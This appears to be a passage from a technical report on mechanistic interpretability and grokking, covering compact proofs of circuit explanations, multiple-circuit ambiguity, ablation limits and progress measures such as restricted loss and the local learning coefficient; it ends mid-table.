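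The account also explains why networks learn some irreps more often than others. They learn the standard irrep much more often than a closely related irrep that is also made of 4 × 4 matrices. The related irrep's smallest ρ-set has ten vectors, so a complete circuit needs 100 neurons, compared with 25 for the standard irrep. The 6 × 6 irrep needs 20 vectors and 400 neurons. Chughtai and colleagues trained 50 networks, and none of them learned it.

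### From an explanation to a guarantee

*Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (Gross, Agrawal and colleagues, 2024) introduced a stricter test of explanations, using small transformers that output the largest of several numbers. Running such a network on every input proves how accurate it is, but this takes the most computation and requires no understanding of the network. A correct explanation should allow a shorter proof. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) describes the method as a way to assess an explanation's accuracy and simplicity together, since a good explanation should give a bound that is tight and takes little computation.

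For the permutation networks, Wu and colleagues wrote a program with four steps.

1. Build an idealized network. The explanation labels each neuron with an irrep, two vectors and a direction. From these labels the program computes the weights the neuron would have if the explanation were exactly right.
2. Find the idealized network's margin, the lead of the correct logit over the best wrong one. Its logit for z depends only on x⁻¹zy⁻¹, which makes the margin the same for all 14,400 pairs, so a single run is enough.
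3. Bound the distance between the two networks. For each pair, the program uses the differences in weights to compute how far the real logits could be from the idealized ones in the worst case.
4. Count the pairs for which the margin exceeds the distance. The real network must answer all of these correctly, so their share is a guaranteed minimum accuracy.

Suppose the margin is 10, the real network's correct logit is at most 3 lower than the idealized one, and its wrong logits are at most 4 higher. Then the correct answer still leads by at least 3.

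The program must never overstate the accuracy, even when the labels are wrong, so the labels can come from an unreliable method. Wrong labels produce an idealized network far from the real one, and the guarantee drops towards zero. Wu and colleagues ran an automatic clustering procedure several times for each network and kept the result with the highest guarantee. They did not count this search in the running time.

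They trained 100 networks on permutations of five objects. Brute force took an average of 2.20 seconds per network, and the proof took 0.75 seconds. The proof guaranteed an accuracy of at least 95% for 45% of the networks and guaranteed nothing for about half. The proof's speed advantage should grow with larger groups, because its running time is proportional to the square of the number of permutations, while brute force takes time proportional to the cube.

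The same exercise with the coset account gave a guarantee of 0% for every network. The account specifies which permutations a neuron treats alike, but not the values assigned to the cosets, the exact output weights or the bias, so the program had to assume the worst about them. The account based on matrix multiplication does not explain the ReLU step, and Wu and colleagues got no useful guarantee from it either.

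They found that their own account failed in 45% of the networks, where the direction a varied between neurons or some pairs of vectors were missing. The networks with a varying direction also had higher losses and larger weights, which suggests that training had settled on a poorer solution. All the networks passed the checks for irreps and cosets, so those checks had not revealed these failures. Among networks trained on the 60 even permutations of five objects, 78% deviated from the account.

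### ReLU layers as numerical integration

Yip and colleagues applied the same standard to modular addition. In their transformers with fixed attention, each neuron has an input phase φ and an output phase of 2φ. Apart from the Pizza's factor |cos(w(a − b)/2)|, the neurons at one frequency add up terms of the form

ReLU(cos(w(a + b)/2 + φ)) cos(wc + 2φ).

With infinitely many neurons and evenly spread phases, the sum becomes an integral over φ from −π to π, equal to exactly (2/3)cos(w(a + b − c)). A real network has finitely many neurons, so it approximates the integral with rectangles, one per neuron. The neuron's phase determines where its rectangle samples the curve, and the overall size of the neuron's weights determines the rectangle's width.

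This picture gives a bound on the error without running the network on any input. ReLU again splits into a linear half, whose integral is zero, and an absolute-value half, whose curve has a slope of at most 2. At a distance d from the sampled point, the curve therefore differs from the rectangle's height by at most 2d. Adding up these differences requires only the phases and widths, so computing the bound takes time proportional to the number of neurons, and the bound holds for every a, b and c.

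In the main network, the actual errors at the four key frequencies were between 3% and 5% of the integral's average size. The bounds on these errors, which also allow for output phases that are not exactly doubled, were between 48% and 70%. A bound below 100% is informative, but these are roughly 11 to 16 times the actual errors. They are loose because they add up all the errors as if they had the same sign, whereas in the network a rectangle that is too high partly cancels one that is too low.

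Yip and colleagues trained 151 networks and calculated bounds for the 100 in which every neuron had matching input and output frequencies. The actual error was below 10% at 82% of these networks' key frequencies. At those frequencies, the median bound was 40%, compared with 85% for a naive method. These figures apply only to the layer's approximation of the integral and don't guarantee the whole network's accuracy. Wu and colleagues suspect that their permutation networks with missing pairs also approximate a sum in this way.

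### Many circuits for one behavior

A proof can confirm an explanation without showing that it is the only one. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) studied networks small enough to test every possible circuit. One network had two hidden layers of three neurons each and computed XOR, which is 1 when exactly one of two input bits is 1. They found 85 circuits in it that still computed XOR perfectly when everything else was removed. The neurons of each circuit could be read as logic gates in an average of 536 consistent ways.

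They also worked in the opposite direction, starting from a candidate algorithm and looking for neurons that behave like its variables when activations from one input replace those from another. They tried two algorithms and found 159 perfect matches, with at least one for each algorithm. As the hidden layers grew from two to five neurons, the median number of circuit interpretations rose from 38 to 910,000. Training a network on several logic functions at once reduced the number of interpretations, at least up to four functions.

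Such counts may exaggerate the disagreement, because adding a harmless connection to a perfect circuit can produce another perfect circuit. But Méloux and colleagues found that more than one circuit remained even when they kept only the sparsest. They suggest requiring an explanation to account for all of a network's internal states and justify whatever it omits. Compact proofs partly meet this requirement, since every difference between the real and idealized weights weakens the guarantee.

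The problem seems to persist in language models. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) reports evidence of it in models with up to 1.4 billion parameters. It is less clear whether the alternative circuits do the same thing. The paper's title suggests they do, but *Explanation Multiplicity* (2026) found that its circuits were not functionally interchangeable.

### What ablations, interventions and proofs can show

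An ablation shows that the output depends on a component, given a particular replacement value, but it doesn't show what the component contributes. Yavuz (2026), in *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?*, selected 12 neurons in a small language model answering questions about capital cities. Setting them to zero cut the correct answer's lead over the alternative by 27%, while zeroing random neurons had almost no effect. But replacing the 12 neurons' values with their values from other capital questions changed nothing, because those values were nearly the same for every question. The model's performance depended on these neurons, but there was no evidence that they carried information about a particular city.

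A successful ablation does not show that a component is specific to one task. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) found that circuits built from whole layers and attention heads recur across examples of a task, and that removing them does more harm than removing random components. However, the circuits for different tasks overlap heavily.

Copying in activations from a chosen input is more informative, because the explanation has to predict the new answer. In one of the riddles Yavuz used, the model has to identify Simba on the way to the answer, Scar, the villain of *The Lion King*. Copying 12 neurons' activations from a question about the main character made the model answer Simba. The same method worked on 9 of 11 riddles in that model, and copying random neurons never had this effect. But activations from an unrelated riddle also removed most of the correct answer's lead, so part of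 the effect was disruption.

Yavuz also tested all 4,096 subsets of each 12-neuron group. In the Lion King example, four of the neurons were enough to change the answer. Across three models, 28 groups changed an answer, and 17 of them contained two non-overlapping subsets that could each change it alone. A sufficient group is therefore not necessarily the only one, and removing it may have little effect if another can produce the same result.

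A proof's guarantee covers every input in the specified set and cannot exceed the true accuracy, but a proof may fail because its inequalities are crude, even when the explanation is good. Wu and colleagues accept that some of the worst-case assumptions in their coset proof may have been stronger than necessary. Success also depends on which quantity is bounded, since their methods gave meaningful bounds on accuracy but not on the loss.

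Large models make the inequalities a bigger problem. *Interactions between crosscoder features* (2026) outlines how to generate a proof automatically from a crosscoder, a tool that describes the activations of many layers with one shared set of features. The proof passes an error bound from layer to layer:

new bound ≤ K × old bound + error added by this layer,

where K is the most that the layer can stretch a difference between two inputs. If K were 2 in each of ten layers, an initial error of 0.01 could grow to more than 10. Part of the error added by each layer comes from features that interact at the same neuron. In a story-writing model with 33 million parameters, the strongest feature accounted for an average of 30% of the total feature input to a neuron. Penalizing interactions during the crosscoder's training raised this to 60% at almost no cost in accuracy of reconstruction. The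 resulting bounds are informative for single layers of neurons, but not yet for a whole language model.

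## Turning a known circuit into a progress measure

Progress measures existed before researchers derived them from known circuits. For sparse parity, Barak and colleagues used theory to predict which weights would grow while accuracy stayed flat.

### The Fourier gap in sparse parity

Let y be the correct answer, the product of the k hidden bits among the n input bits. Take a single neuron that outputs ReLU(x₁ + x₂ + ... + xₙ), so that all its weights start at 1, and let the loss be −y times this output. The slope of the loss with respect to weight i is the average over all inputs of

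−y · xᵢ · s(x),

where s(x) is 1 if the bits add up to a positive number and 0 otherwise. If bit i is one of the hidden bits, it occurs twice in y · xᵢ and cancels, because xᵢ² = 1. This leaves a product of k − 1 bits. If bit i is irrelevant, the product has k + 1 bits. Apart from the minus sign, each slope is therefore a coefficient of s in the Walsh basis. The function s has a Fourier gap of γ at the hidden set S if

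|ŝ(S⁻)| ≥ |ŝ(S⁺)| + γ

whenever S⁻ is S with one bit removed and S⁺ is S with one bit added. Here ŝ(S) is the average of s(x) times the product of the bits in S.

With five bits, two of them hidden, the slopes are −0.1875 for the hidden bits and +0.0625 for the others. Gradient descent raises the two hidden weights and lowers the other three by a third as much. The gap shrinks quickly on larger problems. With 51 bits, four of them hidden, the slopes are about 0.0011 in size for the hidden bits and 0.00007 for the others. A single example gives a slope of −1, 0 or 1, so the signal in the hidden weights matches the noise only after nearly 400,000 examples.

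With small batches, each weight takes a random walk with a slight drift, which is strongest for the weights on the hidden bits. The drift grows in proportion to the number of steps, while the noise grows only with the square root of that number, so the drift eventually exceeds the noise. This is why Barak and colleagues chose the largest movement of any weight as a progress measure. In their plots, the loss began to fall only once the weights on the hidden bits had outgrown all the others.

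Their proofs cover parts of this process. One theorem shows that a two-layer ReLU network learns the hidden set, but it assumes special starting weights, an even k and batches so large that the hidden bits stand out after one step. Another explains the plateau in an idealized network that divides the bits into k blocks with one hidden bit each, takes a weighted sum of each block and multiplies the sums. The weight on each hidden bit grows at a rate equal to the product of the weights on the other hidden bits. If k = 3 and these weights start at 1, each one equals w = 1/(1 − t) at time t, which reaches 10 at t = 0.9 and 100 at t = 0.99. The error stays near 50% until w is comparable to the combined effect of the other bits in its block. When the blocks are large, nearly all of the training time therefore passes before the error drops to 49%.

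Barak and colleagues also calculated gaps in small cases that the proofs do not cover. With random starting weights, the gaps were often comparable to those with equal weights. In a neuron with a sine activation, the gap tended to grow during training, which the theory does not explain. For odd k, the symmetry of s makes both coefficients zero, so some networks fail unless the neuron has a constant offset.

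### Restricted and excluded loss

Nanda and colleagues started from a finished network instead of a theory. Their procedure has four steps.

1. List the circuit's components in the final network. For addition modulo 113, these are the five key frequencies.
2. Load a saved checkpoint and compute its logits for all 12,769 pairs.
3. Split the logits into the part that belongs to the key components and the rest.
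4. Measure the loss with only the first part (restricted loss) and with only the second (excluded loss), and plot both beside the ordinary training and test loss.

If ℓ stands for a checkpoint's logits, K for their key part and m for their constant term, then

restricted loss = loss of (m + K), and excluded loss = training loss of (ℓ − K).

For each possible answer, the logits fill a 113 × 113 grid, which the Fourier transform rewrites as a sum of products of waves. K contains 20 of these products, four for each key frequency w: cos(wa)cos(wb), sin(wa)sin(wb), sin(wa)cos(wb) and cos(wa)sin(wb). The circuit needs these products to form cos(w(a + b)) and sin(w(a + b)), but they can also form waves in a − b, so the filter can let through slightly more than the circuit's output.

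Excluded loss is measured on training data because it is meant to show how much the network still relies on memory. Suppose a network has only memorized, and gives the correct answer a score of 20 on every training pair and all other answers 0. This lookup table is spread over thousands of Fourier terms, so removing 20 of them lowers the correct score by only about 3%, and the training loss stays close to zero. A network that uses only the addition circuit has nothing useful left after the removal, so its loss rises at least to 4.73, the loss from guessing. If memory and the circuit each supply 10 of the 20 points, the ordinary training loss is about 0.0000002 and the excluded loss is about 0.005. On unseen pairs, the excluded loss would be high in all three cases, because memorized answers don't help there.

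### Memorization, circuit formation and cleanup

Nanda and colleagues divided the training of their main network into three phases:

| | Memorization | Circuit formation | Cleanup |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training steps | 0–1,400 | 1,400–9,400 | 9,400–14,000 |
| Training loss | falls | flat | stays low |
| Test loss | high | flat | drops suddenly |
| Restricted loss | high | starts to fall | keeps falling |
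| Excluded loss | falls | rises | levels off |
| Gini coefficient | nearly flat | rises slowly | rises sharply |

The Gini coefficient here covers both the embedding and the map from neurons to answers. The sum of squared weights falls smoothly during circuit formation and sharply during cleanup.

The rise in excluded loss is the clearest sign that the network keeps changing while its training loss hardly moves. From step 1,400 on, its answers to the training questions depend more and more on the key frequencies. Test loss stays high because the memorized part still adds noise to the logits for unseen pairs. During cleanup, weight decay removes this part, since the circuit can reach the same training loss with smaller weights. The sudden improvement on unseen pairs therefore comes after most of the circuit has formed. The circuit is not yet complete at step 9,400, because restricted loss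 keeps falling throughout cleanup.

Nanda and colleagues also measured restricted accuracy, which rose before ordinary test accuracy. They concluded that the network had learned to generalize before it removed the noise. However, restricted accuracy can mislead, because the filter uses the logits for all pairs, including the memorized ones. When the filter is applied to the lookup table above, it produces a faint copy of the circuit's output, a wave cos(w(a + b − c)) of height 0.1 at each key frequency. Waves this small barely change the loss, since the finished network needs a height of about 7. But accuracy ignores scale, so even a network with no circuit could score well above chance. Restricted loss is therefore the better measure.

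The runs with different weight decay support the link between the measures and grokking. Without weight decay, the network failed to grok and its excluded loss never rose, which suggests that the circuit never formed. Grokking came sooner with stronger decay, typically taking about 3,000 steps at a decay of 3, between 5,000 and 10,000 at a decay of 1, and 20,000 at a decay of 0.3. (The paper swaps the 3,000 and 20,000 figures, which contradicts its own description and appears to be a slip.) For addition modulo 53, the network grokked with a decay of 5 but not with a decay of 1. Nanda and colleagues suggest that a smaller table takes less weight to memorize, so stronger decay is needed to move the network away from memorizing.

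Other networks pass through different phases. In the attention-free networks that He and colleagues studied, most unneeded frequencies disappear while the weights are still growing, and weight decay then drives a slow cleanup. *Mapping the Emergence of Regularization-Driven Dynamics in Grokking* (2026) reports only a short early warning on a parity task, where restricted loss began to fall about 50 passes over the data before test loss did.

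### Permutation composition

Chughtai and colleagues applied the same procedure to permutations of five objects, with irreps in place of frequencies. They filtered the neurons' activations instead of the logits. To compute restricted loss, they kept only the 17 of 128 dimensions that carry ρ(xy) for the standard and sign irreps. To compute excluded loss, they removed only those 17.

The three phases appeared again but together took much longer: memorization until about step 2,000, circuit formation from 2,200 to 87,000, and cleanup from 87,000 to 120,000. The sum of squared weights peaked at the end of memorization. Chughtai and colleagues also divided test loss by restricted loss. A high ratio means the circuit already works well by itself but noise still worsens the full network's answers. The ratio rose during memorization and dropped sharply near the end of cleanup.

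Tracking each irrep separately shows that the phases overlap. The sign irrep appeared in the logits around step 250, in the middle of memorization, and the standard irrep appeared only around step 50,000. The sign irrep alone cannot solve the task, because knowing whether the answer is even or odd still leaves 60 candidates. In the finished network, removing the sign irrep from the logits raises the loss to 0.0006, while removing the standard irrep raises it to 7.23. In a run with different starting weights, the network grokked twice. Test loss first fell when cleanup exposed the standard irrep, then stalled while the network learned a 5 × 5 irrep, and fell again around step 100,000 or later.

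The procedure worked less well when Chughtai and colleagues applied it to other groups. These are averages over four transformers for each task:

| Task | Test loss | Restricted loss | Excluded loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Permutations of five objects | 1.4 × 10⁻⁷ | 4.4 × 10⁻⁹ | 17.8 |
| Addition modulo 113 | 2.7 × 10⁻⁷ | 0.021 | 9.4 |
| Addition modulo 118 | 1.7 × 10⁻⁷ | 0.255 | 15.9 |

For permutations, the circuit did better without the rest of the network, as expected. For addition modulo 113, the restricted loss was 0.021, about 80,000 times the test loss. That is still far below the loss from guessing, so the measure could track most of the circuit's growth, but the filter had removed something the finished networks used. Restricted loss exceeded test loss in 14 of the 16 networks trained on addition, including those without attention.

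This is puzzling because Nanda and colleagues found the opposite for the same task and architecture, even with their strictest ablation. Chughtai and colleagues do not explain the high values, which could come from how they chose the key irreps or built the filter. A researcher should therefore check that restricted loss is low in the final network before using it on earlier checkpoints.

### Subtraction and polynomials

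Furuta and colleagues found a more serious failure in subtraction modulo 97. They split the logits into key-frequency terms, non-key-frequency terms and a residual, which is what remains after subtracting both. They then measured the loss when keeping different parts. Guessing gives a loss of 4.57.

| Parts of the logits kept | Addition | Subtraction |
|---|---|---|
| All | 1.0 × 10⁻⁷ | 1.3 × 10⁻⁷ |
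| Key frequencies and residual | 1.0 × 10⁻⁷ | 5.3 × 10⁻⁶ |
| Key and non-key frequencies | 5.0 × 10⁻⁸ | 0.56 |
| Key frequencies only (restricted loss) | 5.0 × 10⁻⁸ | 0.71 |
| Non-key frequencies and residual | 5.4 | 21.9 |

For subtraction, the finished network's restricted loss was about five million times its ordinary loss. Furuta and colleagues point to "dependent" frequencies, which fall below the threshold for key frequencies but whose removal makes the restricted loss worse. They found none for addition. A progress measure based only on key frequencies would miss the contribution of dependent frequencies at every checkpoint.

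Dependent frequencies seem to be the smaller problem. In their own experiments, removing all non-key frequencies raised the loss about 40-fold, but only to 5.3 × 10⁻⁶, while removing the residual raised it to 0.56. Most of what the filter misses in subtraction is therefore outside the single-frequency terms, so lowering the threshold to admit more frequencies would not recover it.

For polynomials such as ab + b, Furuta and colleagues had no circuit to isolate, so they tracked the shape of the spectrum. Fourier frequency density (FFD) is the share of cosine and sine coefficients that are more than half as strong as the strongest of their kind. It is low when a few frequencies dominate. The Fourier coefficient ratio (FCR) compares the cosine strength Cₖ with the sine strength Sₖ at each frequency:

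FCR = average over k of min(Cₖ/Sₖ, Sₖ/Cₖ).

It is low when most frequencies are nearly pure cosines or nearly pure sines.

In the embedding, FFD fell for addition and subtraction, FCR fell for multiplication, and both fell for ab + b. For sums of powers, aⁿ + bⁿ, FCR fell further when n was even. Symmetry may explain this. An even power is the same for a and −a, so a network can give both numbers the same embedding, and such an embedding contains only cosines. FFD did not change for a² + ab + b², which the network failed to learn from 30% of the table.

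These two numbers are weaker evidence than restricted loss. They describe the weights without testing what the network can do with them, and they changed at about the same time as test accuracy, so they were little help in predicting it. The timing also depends on the cutoff of one half. With a lower cutoff, FFD began to fall only after test accuracy had reached 100%. Furuta and colleagues chose one half after seeing these comparisons, so the close match with accuracy is partly a result of that choice.

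### Choices that change the curves

Studies define a key component differently. Nanda and colleagues took the frequencies with clearly nonzero coefficients in the map from neurons to answers. Chughtai and colleagues required an irrep's predictions to correlate with the logits above 0.005, and Furuta and colleagues required that removing a frequency raise the loss by more than 10⁻⁹. Taking a fixed number of components is no safer. In *A Systematic Empirical Study of Grokking* (2026), the five strongest frequencies held 98.5% of the embedding's energy in a transformer but only about 75% in networks without attention.

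One way to avoid a single cutoff is to plot the result for every possible number of components. *Grokking Can Be Steered* (2026) ranks the frequencies by their strength in the first layer, then keeps or removes the top k for a range of values of k. As a control, it does the same with k random frequencies and averages the results over 20 draws. The control matters because removing enough frequencies of any kind will damage a network.

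Checkpoints have to be close enough together to capture the changes. If they were saved every 2,000 steps, then by the first checkpoint after the start, the addition network would have finished memorizing and the permutation network would have learned the sign irrep. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) recommends storing the full course of training. If storage is limited, it makes sense to save most often early in training and around the jump in test accuracy.

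Several runs are also necessary, but averaging their curves can hide the phases. Nanda and colleagues trained five addition networks, which all finished memorizing around step 1,400. Circuit formation and cleanup came at different times in different runs, so an average would turn five sharp drops into one gradual decline. Each run needs its own list of key frequencies.

A list of components chosen from the final network can omit ones that mattered only earlier in training. Chughtai and colleagues saw some small networks lose the sign irrep late in training, freeing capacity for a larger one. Such a list would leave out the sign irrep, so the restricted loss would miss its earlier contribution. For modular addition, a partial remedy is to compute the excluded loss separately for each of the 56 frequencies and take the highest value at each checkpoint. Nanda and colleagues found that this gave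 broadly similar curves without using the final list. It still requires knowing that the network uses frequencies, and *Two Speeds of Learning* (2026) notes that all these measures rely on the algebraic structure of their task.

*Quiet Feature Learning in Algorithmic Tasks* (2025) argues that these measures show a network's weights becoming more like the final solution, but not that the network already computes interpretable intermediate values. This is a fair description of weight movement and the Gini coefficient. Restricted loss goes further because it tests whether part of the network's output can already answer the questions. It does not examine the steps that produce that output.

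The order of the curves also does not prove that one change caused another. *What needs to go right for an induction head?* (2024) calls the evidence from progress measures largely correlational, though it acknowledges that they are convenient because they need only saved checkpoints. Its alternative, clamping, is to fix selected parts of the computation during training and measure how quickly the remaining parts form. This requires new training runs, but it can show whether one part of a circuit was delaying another.

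## Measuring progress when the circuit is unknown

Restricted and excluded loss can be computed only after someone has worked out the network's circuit. For most networks nobody has done this, so researchers have looked for measures that need only the weights, the losses or labels for the data. Such measures can show that a network is changing while its accuracy stays flat, but they usually don't show what it is learning.

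### Representation and readout

In *Two Speeds of Learning* (2026), Chou, Uzdelewicz and colleagues split a network at its last linear layer. Everything before that layer is the encoder φ, which turns an input into a vector called the representation. The last layer is the readout W, which turns the representation into logits:

logits = W φ(input).

In the transformer that adds modulo 113, φ(input) is the final vector at the equals sign and W is the matrix U. A network can fail on unseen data because its representation is poor or because its readout uses a good one poorly. The network's accuracy doesn't distinguish these causes, so Chou and colleagues track four other kinds of measure: critical dimension, a set of geometric measures that help explain it, the accuracy of a linear probe, and kernel-label alignment.

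Critical dimension measures how robustly a linear rule can separate inputs with different correct answers. Take the representations of all pairs that add up to 7 and all pairs that add up to 8. Project both groups onto n randomly chosen dimensions, and let p(n) be the probability that a flat boundary still separates them. The critical dimension is

N_crit = Σₙ (1 − p(n)),

which is roughly the n at which p(n) passes one half.

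A low value means that many directions separate the groups, not just the best one. Suppose two groups of points are centered at −2 and +2 on the horizontal axis, each with a horizontal standard deviation of 1. Sorting the points by their horizontal position classifies 98% of them correctly, however far the groups spread vertically. Sorting them along a 45-degree line also gives 98% if the vertical standard deviation is 0.1, but only 65% if it is 5. Instead of computing many projections, Chou and colleagues use an equivalent formula. They draw a random vector, find the nearest vector that separates the two groups, and average the squared distance between the two vectors over many draws and pairs of answers. The geometric measures describe what makes this value high or low: how large each group is, how many dimensions it spreads over and how the groups line up.

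The probe gap is the difference in accuracy between a linear probe and the model's own readout. Chou and colleagues freeze the encoder, fit a new readout to the training set with strong weight decay, and compare its accuracy with the model's. If the new readout does much better on unseen inputs, the representation is already good and the old readout is limiting the model's accuracy. A small gap is harder to interpret, because both readouts may be inaccurate.

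Kernel-label alignment compares two tables that have a row and a column for every input. The entry Kᵢⱼ is the dot product of the representations of inputs i and j. This table is the neural tangent kernel of the last layer, and its entries give how strongly a training step on one input changes the readout's output for another. With two possible answers, Yᵢⱼ is +1 if the inputs have the same answer and −1 otherwise. After centering, the alignment is

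(Σ Kᵢⱼ Yᵢⱼ) / (|K| |Y|),

where |K| is the square root of the summed squares.

Suppose two inputs with the same answer have the representations (1, 3) and (1, −3), and two inputs with the other answer have (−1, 3) and (−1, −3). The first coordinate separates the answers, but the alignment is only 0.11 because the irrelevant second coordinate dominates the dot products. Dropping that coordinate raises the alignment to 1. Under idealized conditions, the numerator of the alignment is proportional to the initial rate at which a new readout, starting from zero, would lower the loss.

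### Results on arithmetic, parity and images

Chou and colleagues applied these measures to addition modulo 113, permutations of five objects, and parity with 3 relevant bits out of 40. For each task, they trained a transformer and a network without attention three times each.

Critical dimension fell gradually in all six settings. Between 20% and 80% of its drop on training inputs, and between 5% and 50% of its drop on unseen inputs, came before test accuracy began to rise. The figures for unseen inputs are better evidence of hidden progress, because an encoder can also pull together training inputs with the same answer by memorizing them. At the low end of that range, very little of the improvement was hidden. The parity transformer is weak evidence in either direction, since it grokked in only one of its three runs.

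Kernel-label alignment was higher on training inputs than on unseen ones during the delay before generalization. In the permutation network without attention, for example, the difference peaked around the time training accuracy reached 100% and shrank to zero as the network generalized. Chou and colleagues conclude that the readout fits the training data before the slower encoder has produced features that generalize. The difference was much smaller in runs without grokking, but those runs also used different training settings, including more training data in five of the six cases, so the comparison doesn't isolate the cause.

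The measures led to a different conclusion about handwritten digits, one of the non-arithmetic tasks on which Liu, Michaud and Tegmark had reported grokking. Their recipe for producing it enlarges the starting weights, sixfold in Chou and colleagues' version, and uses only 1,000 of the 60,000 training images. The final test accuracy is about 80%, whereas a support vector machine, an older and simpler method, can reach nearly 98% on these digits. During the wait before test accuracy improved, the probe's accuracy fell and the critical dimension rose, so the representation was getting worse. The gap between training and test accuracy was also much larger for the model's own readout than for the probe.

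With ordinary starting weights and 10,000 images, the delay and both warning signs disappeared. Chou and colleagues therefore describe the late improvement as a readout artifact rather than the delayed discovery of a better representation. They changed the starting weights and the number of images together, so the comparison doesn't show which one caused the delay. They also didn't test the examples from language and molecules.

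The geometric calculations take only about one minute of processor time per checkpoint, or roughly three hours for a run with 200 checkpoints. Their main limitation is that they don't identify an algorithm. Computing a separate critical dimension for every pair of answers produced visible patterns in the networks that grokked, but Chou and colleagues don't interpret them. They also suggest that the two geometric measures of how the groups line up can distinguish the algorithms of transformers from those of networks without attention. However, the paper contradicts itself on whether one of these measures, axis alignment, makes the groups easier or harder to separate.

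### The local learning coefficient

Another measure, the local learning coefficient (LLC), describes how freely the weights can change without raising the loss. It requires no intermediate labels and no division of the network into parts. The LLC comes from singular learning theory, which the mathematician Sumio Watanabe developed for models in which different weights can produce the same outputs.

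Let w* be a setting of the weights at a low point of the loss, and let V(ε) be the volume of nearby settings whose loss is at most ε higher. As ε shrinks towards zero, apart from a possible logarithmic factor,

V(ε) ≈ c ε^λ,

and the exponent λ is the LLC. If a network has one weight and its loss is w², the loss stays below ε when w is between −√ε and √ε. The volume is 2ε^(1/2), so λ is 1/2. If the loss is w⁴, the bottom is flatter and λ is 1/4. With two weights and a loss of w₁² + w₂², the region is a disc of area πε, so λ is 1. If the second weight has no effect on the loss, λ falls back to 1/2. An ordinary bowl in d dimensions has an LLC of d/2, so one can think of 2λ as the effective number of weights.

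This volume is impossible to compute directly for thousands of weights. Lau, Furman and colleagues (2023), in *The Local Learning Coefficient*, introduced an estimate based on sampling. The sampler starts at w* and takes gradient steps with random noise added, while a spring-like term pulls the weights back towards w*. The estimate is

λ̂ = nβ × (average loss of the samples − loss at w*),

where n is the number of training examples and β controls how strongly the sampler favors low loss. On a flat surface the samples can wander without raising the loss, so the estimate is low. If the spring is weak, the average excess loss is 1/(2nβ) for w² and 1/(4nβ) for w⁴, which gives the correct values of 1/2 and 1/4.

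The sampler needs tuning. On linear networks with known LLCs, Lau and colleagues used 10,000 to 50,000 steps and found that the right step size depended on more than network size. *Superposition as Lossy Compression* (2025) used only 500 samples for a small network that adds modulo 53, but chose its settings with a 5 × 5 grid search.

*Using physics-inspired Singular Learning Theory to understand grokking & other phase transitions* (Lakkapragada, 2025) tested the estimate on polynomials and got values below the theoretical ones. This may be because high powers of small numbers are almost zero, so changing their coefficients hardly affects the loss and the sampler moves along these directions as if they were flat. That is likelier than Lakkapragada's suggestion that different polynomials may agree on the restricted range of inputs, since two different polynomials can't agree on an entire interval.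 The estimate therefore depends on what the sampler can detect, which can differ from the mathematical limit.

### What the LLC finds in training

Cullen, Estan-Ruiz and colleagues (2026), in *A Basin-Selection Perspective on Grokking via Singular Learning Theory*, trained 100 networks to add modulo 53, with squaring in place of ReLU. They estimated the LLC from the training data alone. While training accuracy stayed at its maximum, the average LLC rose to a peak and then fell as accuracy on unseen pairs increased. A standard measure of average curvature followed a similar path until the networks had generalized, then started to rise while the LLC kept falling.

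Cullen and colleagues explain the fall with Bayesian statistics. If two solutions fit n training examples equally well and one has an LLC lower by 1, Bayesian inference favors that one by a factor of about n, ignoring constants. They propose that training moves from a memorizing solution with a high LLC to a generalizing one with a lower LLC. But gradient descent is not Bayesian inference, and the argument doesn't predict when the move will happen.

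Their formulas don't explain the fall either. For their main network, which has 1,024 neurons, the formula for memorizing gives at most 27,136 and the formula for the late solution gives 80,896. The two values are not directly comparable, because the first formula treats the input weights as fixed. Cullen and colleagues note that the second value would be lower if many neurons were redundant. They confirmed the second formula's prediction that the final LLC grows linearly with the modulus and with the number of neurons, but the evidence for the fall comes from the measurements.

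Lakkapragada tested whether such quantities can predict the timing of grokking. Of 500 networks trained to add modulo 53, 168 grokked. The change in free energy, which combines the loss and the LLC, was related to the waiting time before grokking in the expected direction, but explained little of its variation. In a second experiment, on small networks that compress features, the direction of the relationship depended on how Lakkapragada detected the transitions.

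The LLC also works on tasks with no algebraic structure. In *Loss Landscape Degeneracy Drives Stagewise Development in Transformers*, Hoogland, Wang and colleagues (2024) estimated the LLC throughout the training of a language model with two attention layers and about 3 million parameters. They divided training into five stages using plateaus in the LLC curve, then looked for matching changes in the model.

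| Steps | What the model learned |
|---|---|
| 0–900 | Which word tends to follow which |
| 900–6,500 | Common short phrases, and use of word positions |
| 6,500–8,500 | Heads that record the previous word |
| 8,500–17,000 | Heads that find an earlier occurrence of the current word |
| After 17,000 | No significant change found |

The two-head circuit described at the start of this report forms during the third and fourth stages. But Hoogland and colleagues identified it with separate measures that rely on earlier work on that circuit, and used the LLC curve only to date the stages. The LLC fell during the third stage, which suggests that the model became simpler in some way, but they could not say how. The two layers of heads had already begun to connect during the second stage, so the stage boundaries do not mark when each part of the circuit starts to form.

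A refinement restricts the sampling to the weights of one component. *Differentiation and Specialization of Attention Heads via the Refined Local Learning Coefficient* (2024) applied this to single attention heads in the same kind of model. The heads' curves started similar and then diverged. By the end of training, heads with low values followed simple rules, such as matching brackets, and heads with high values had memorized many short phrases. The values rank the heads by complexity, which helps a researcher decide which to study first.

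### Quiet features

Researchers who know a standard algorithm for a task can look for its intermediate steps in a network without knowing the network's circuit. In *Quiet Feature Learning in Algorithmic Tasks*, Naidu, Wang and colleagues did this for transformers trained on ten tasks, including binary addition and searching a graph. Training used each example at most once, so memorization did not cause the period when the loss stayed flat.

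They fitted linear probes at every layer and position where an intermediate step applied, using 10,000 examples that the network had not trained on. A network with random weights served as the baseline. They called a feature "quiet" if the probes detected it before the loss fell sharply, and "loud" if it appeared during or after the fall.

Carries were quiet features in both addition and multiplication. In breadth-first search, which explores a graph outward from a starting point, the quiet features were the queue of points to visit next and the list of each point's neighbors. In finding the stretch of a list with the largest sum, the quiet feature was whether the previous number was negative. The largest sum ending at the current number, the central step of the standard algorithm, was a loud feature. Most quiet features were clear only at some positions, usually the early ones. Naidu and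 colleagues suggest that the loss stays flat because a few correct intermediate steps are not enough to produce correct answers.

To test whether the features matter, they shifted the network's internal vector x to the point where the probe is undecided:

x* = x − ((w · x + b) / |w|²) w,

where w and b are the probe's weights and constant. This removes what the probe detects and changes x as little as possible. For comparison, they repeated the operation with random directions.

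| Task and feature | Loss before | Feature removed | Random direction removed |
|---|---|---|---|
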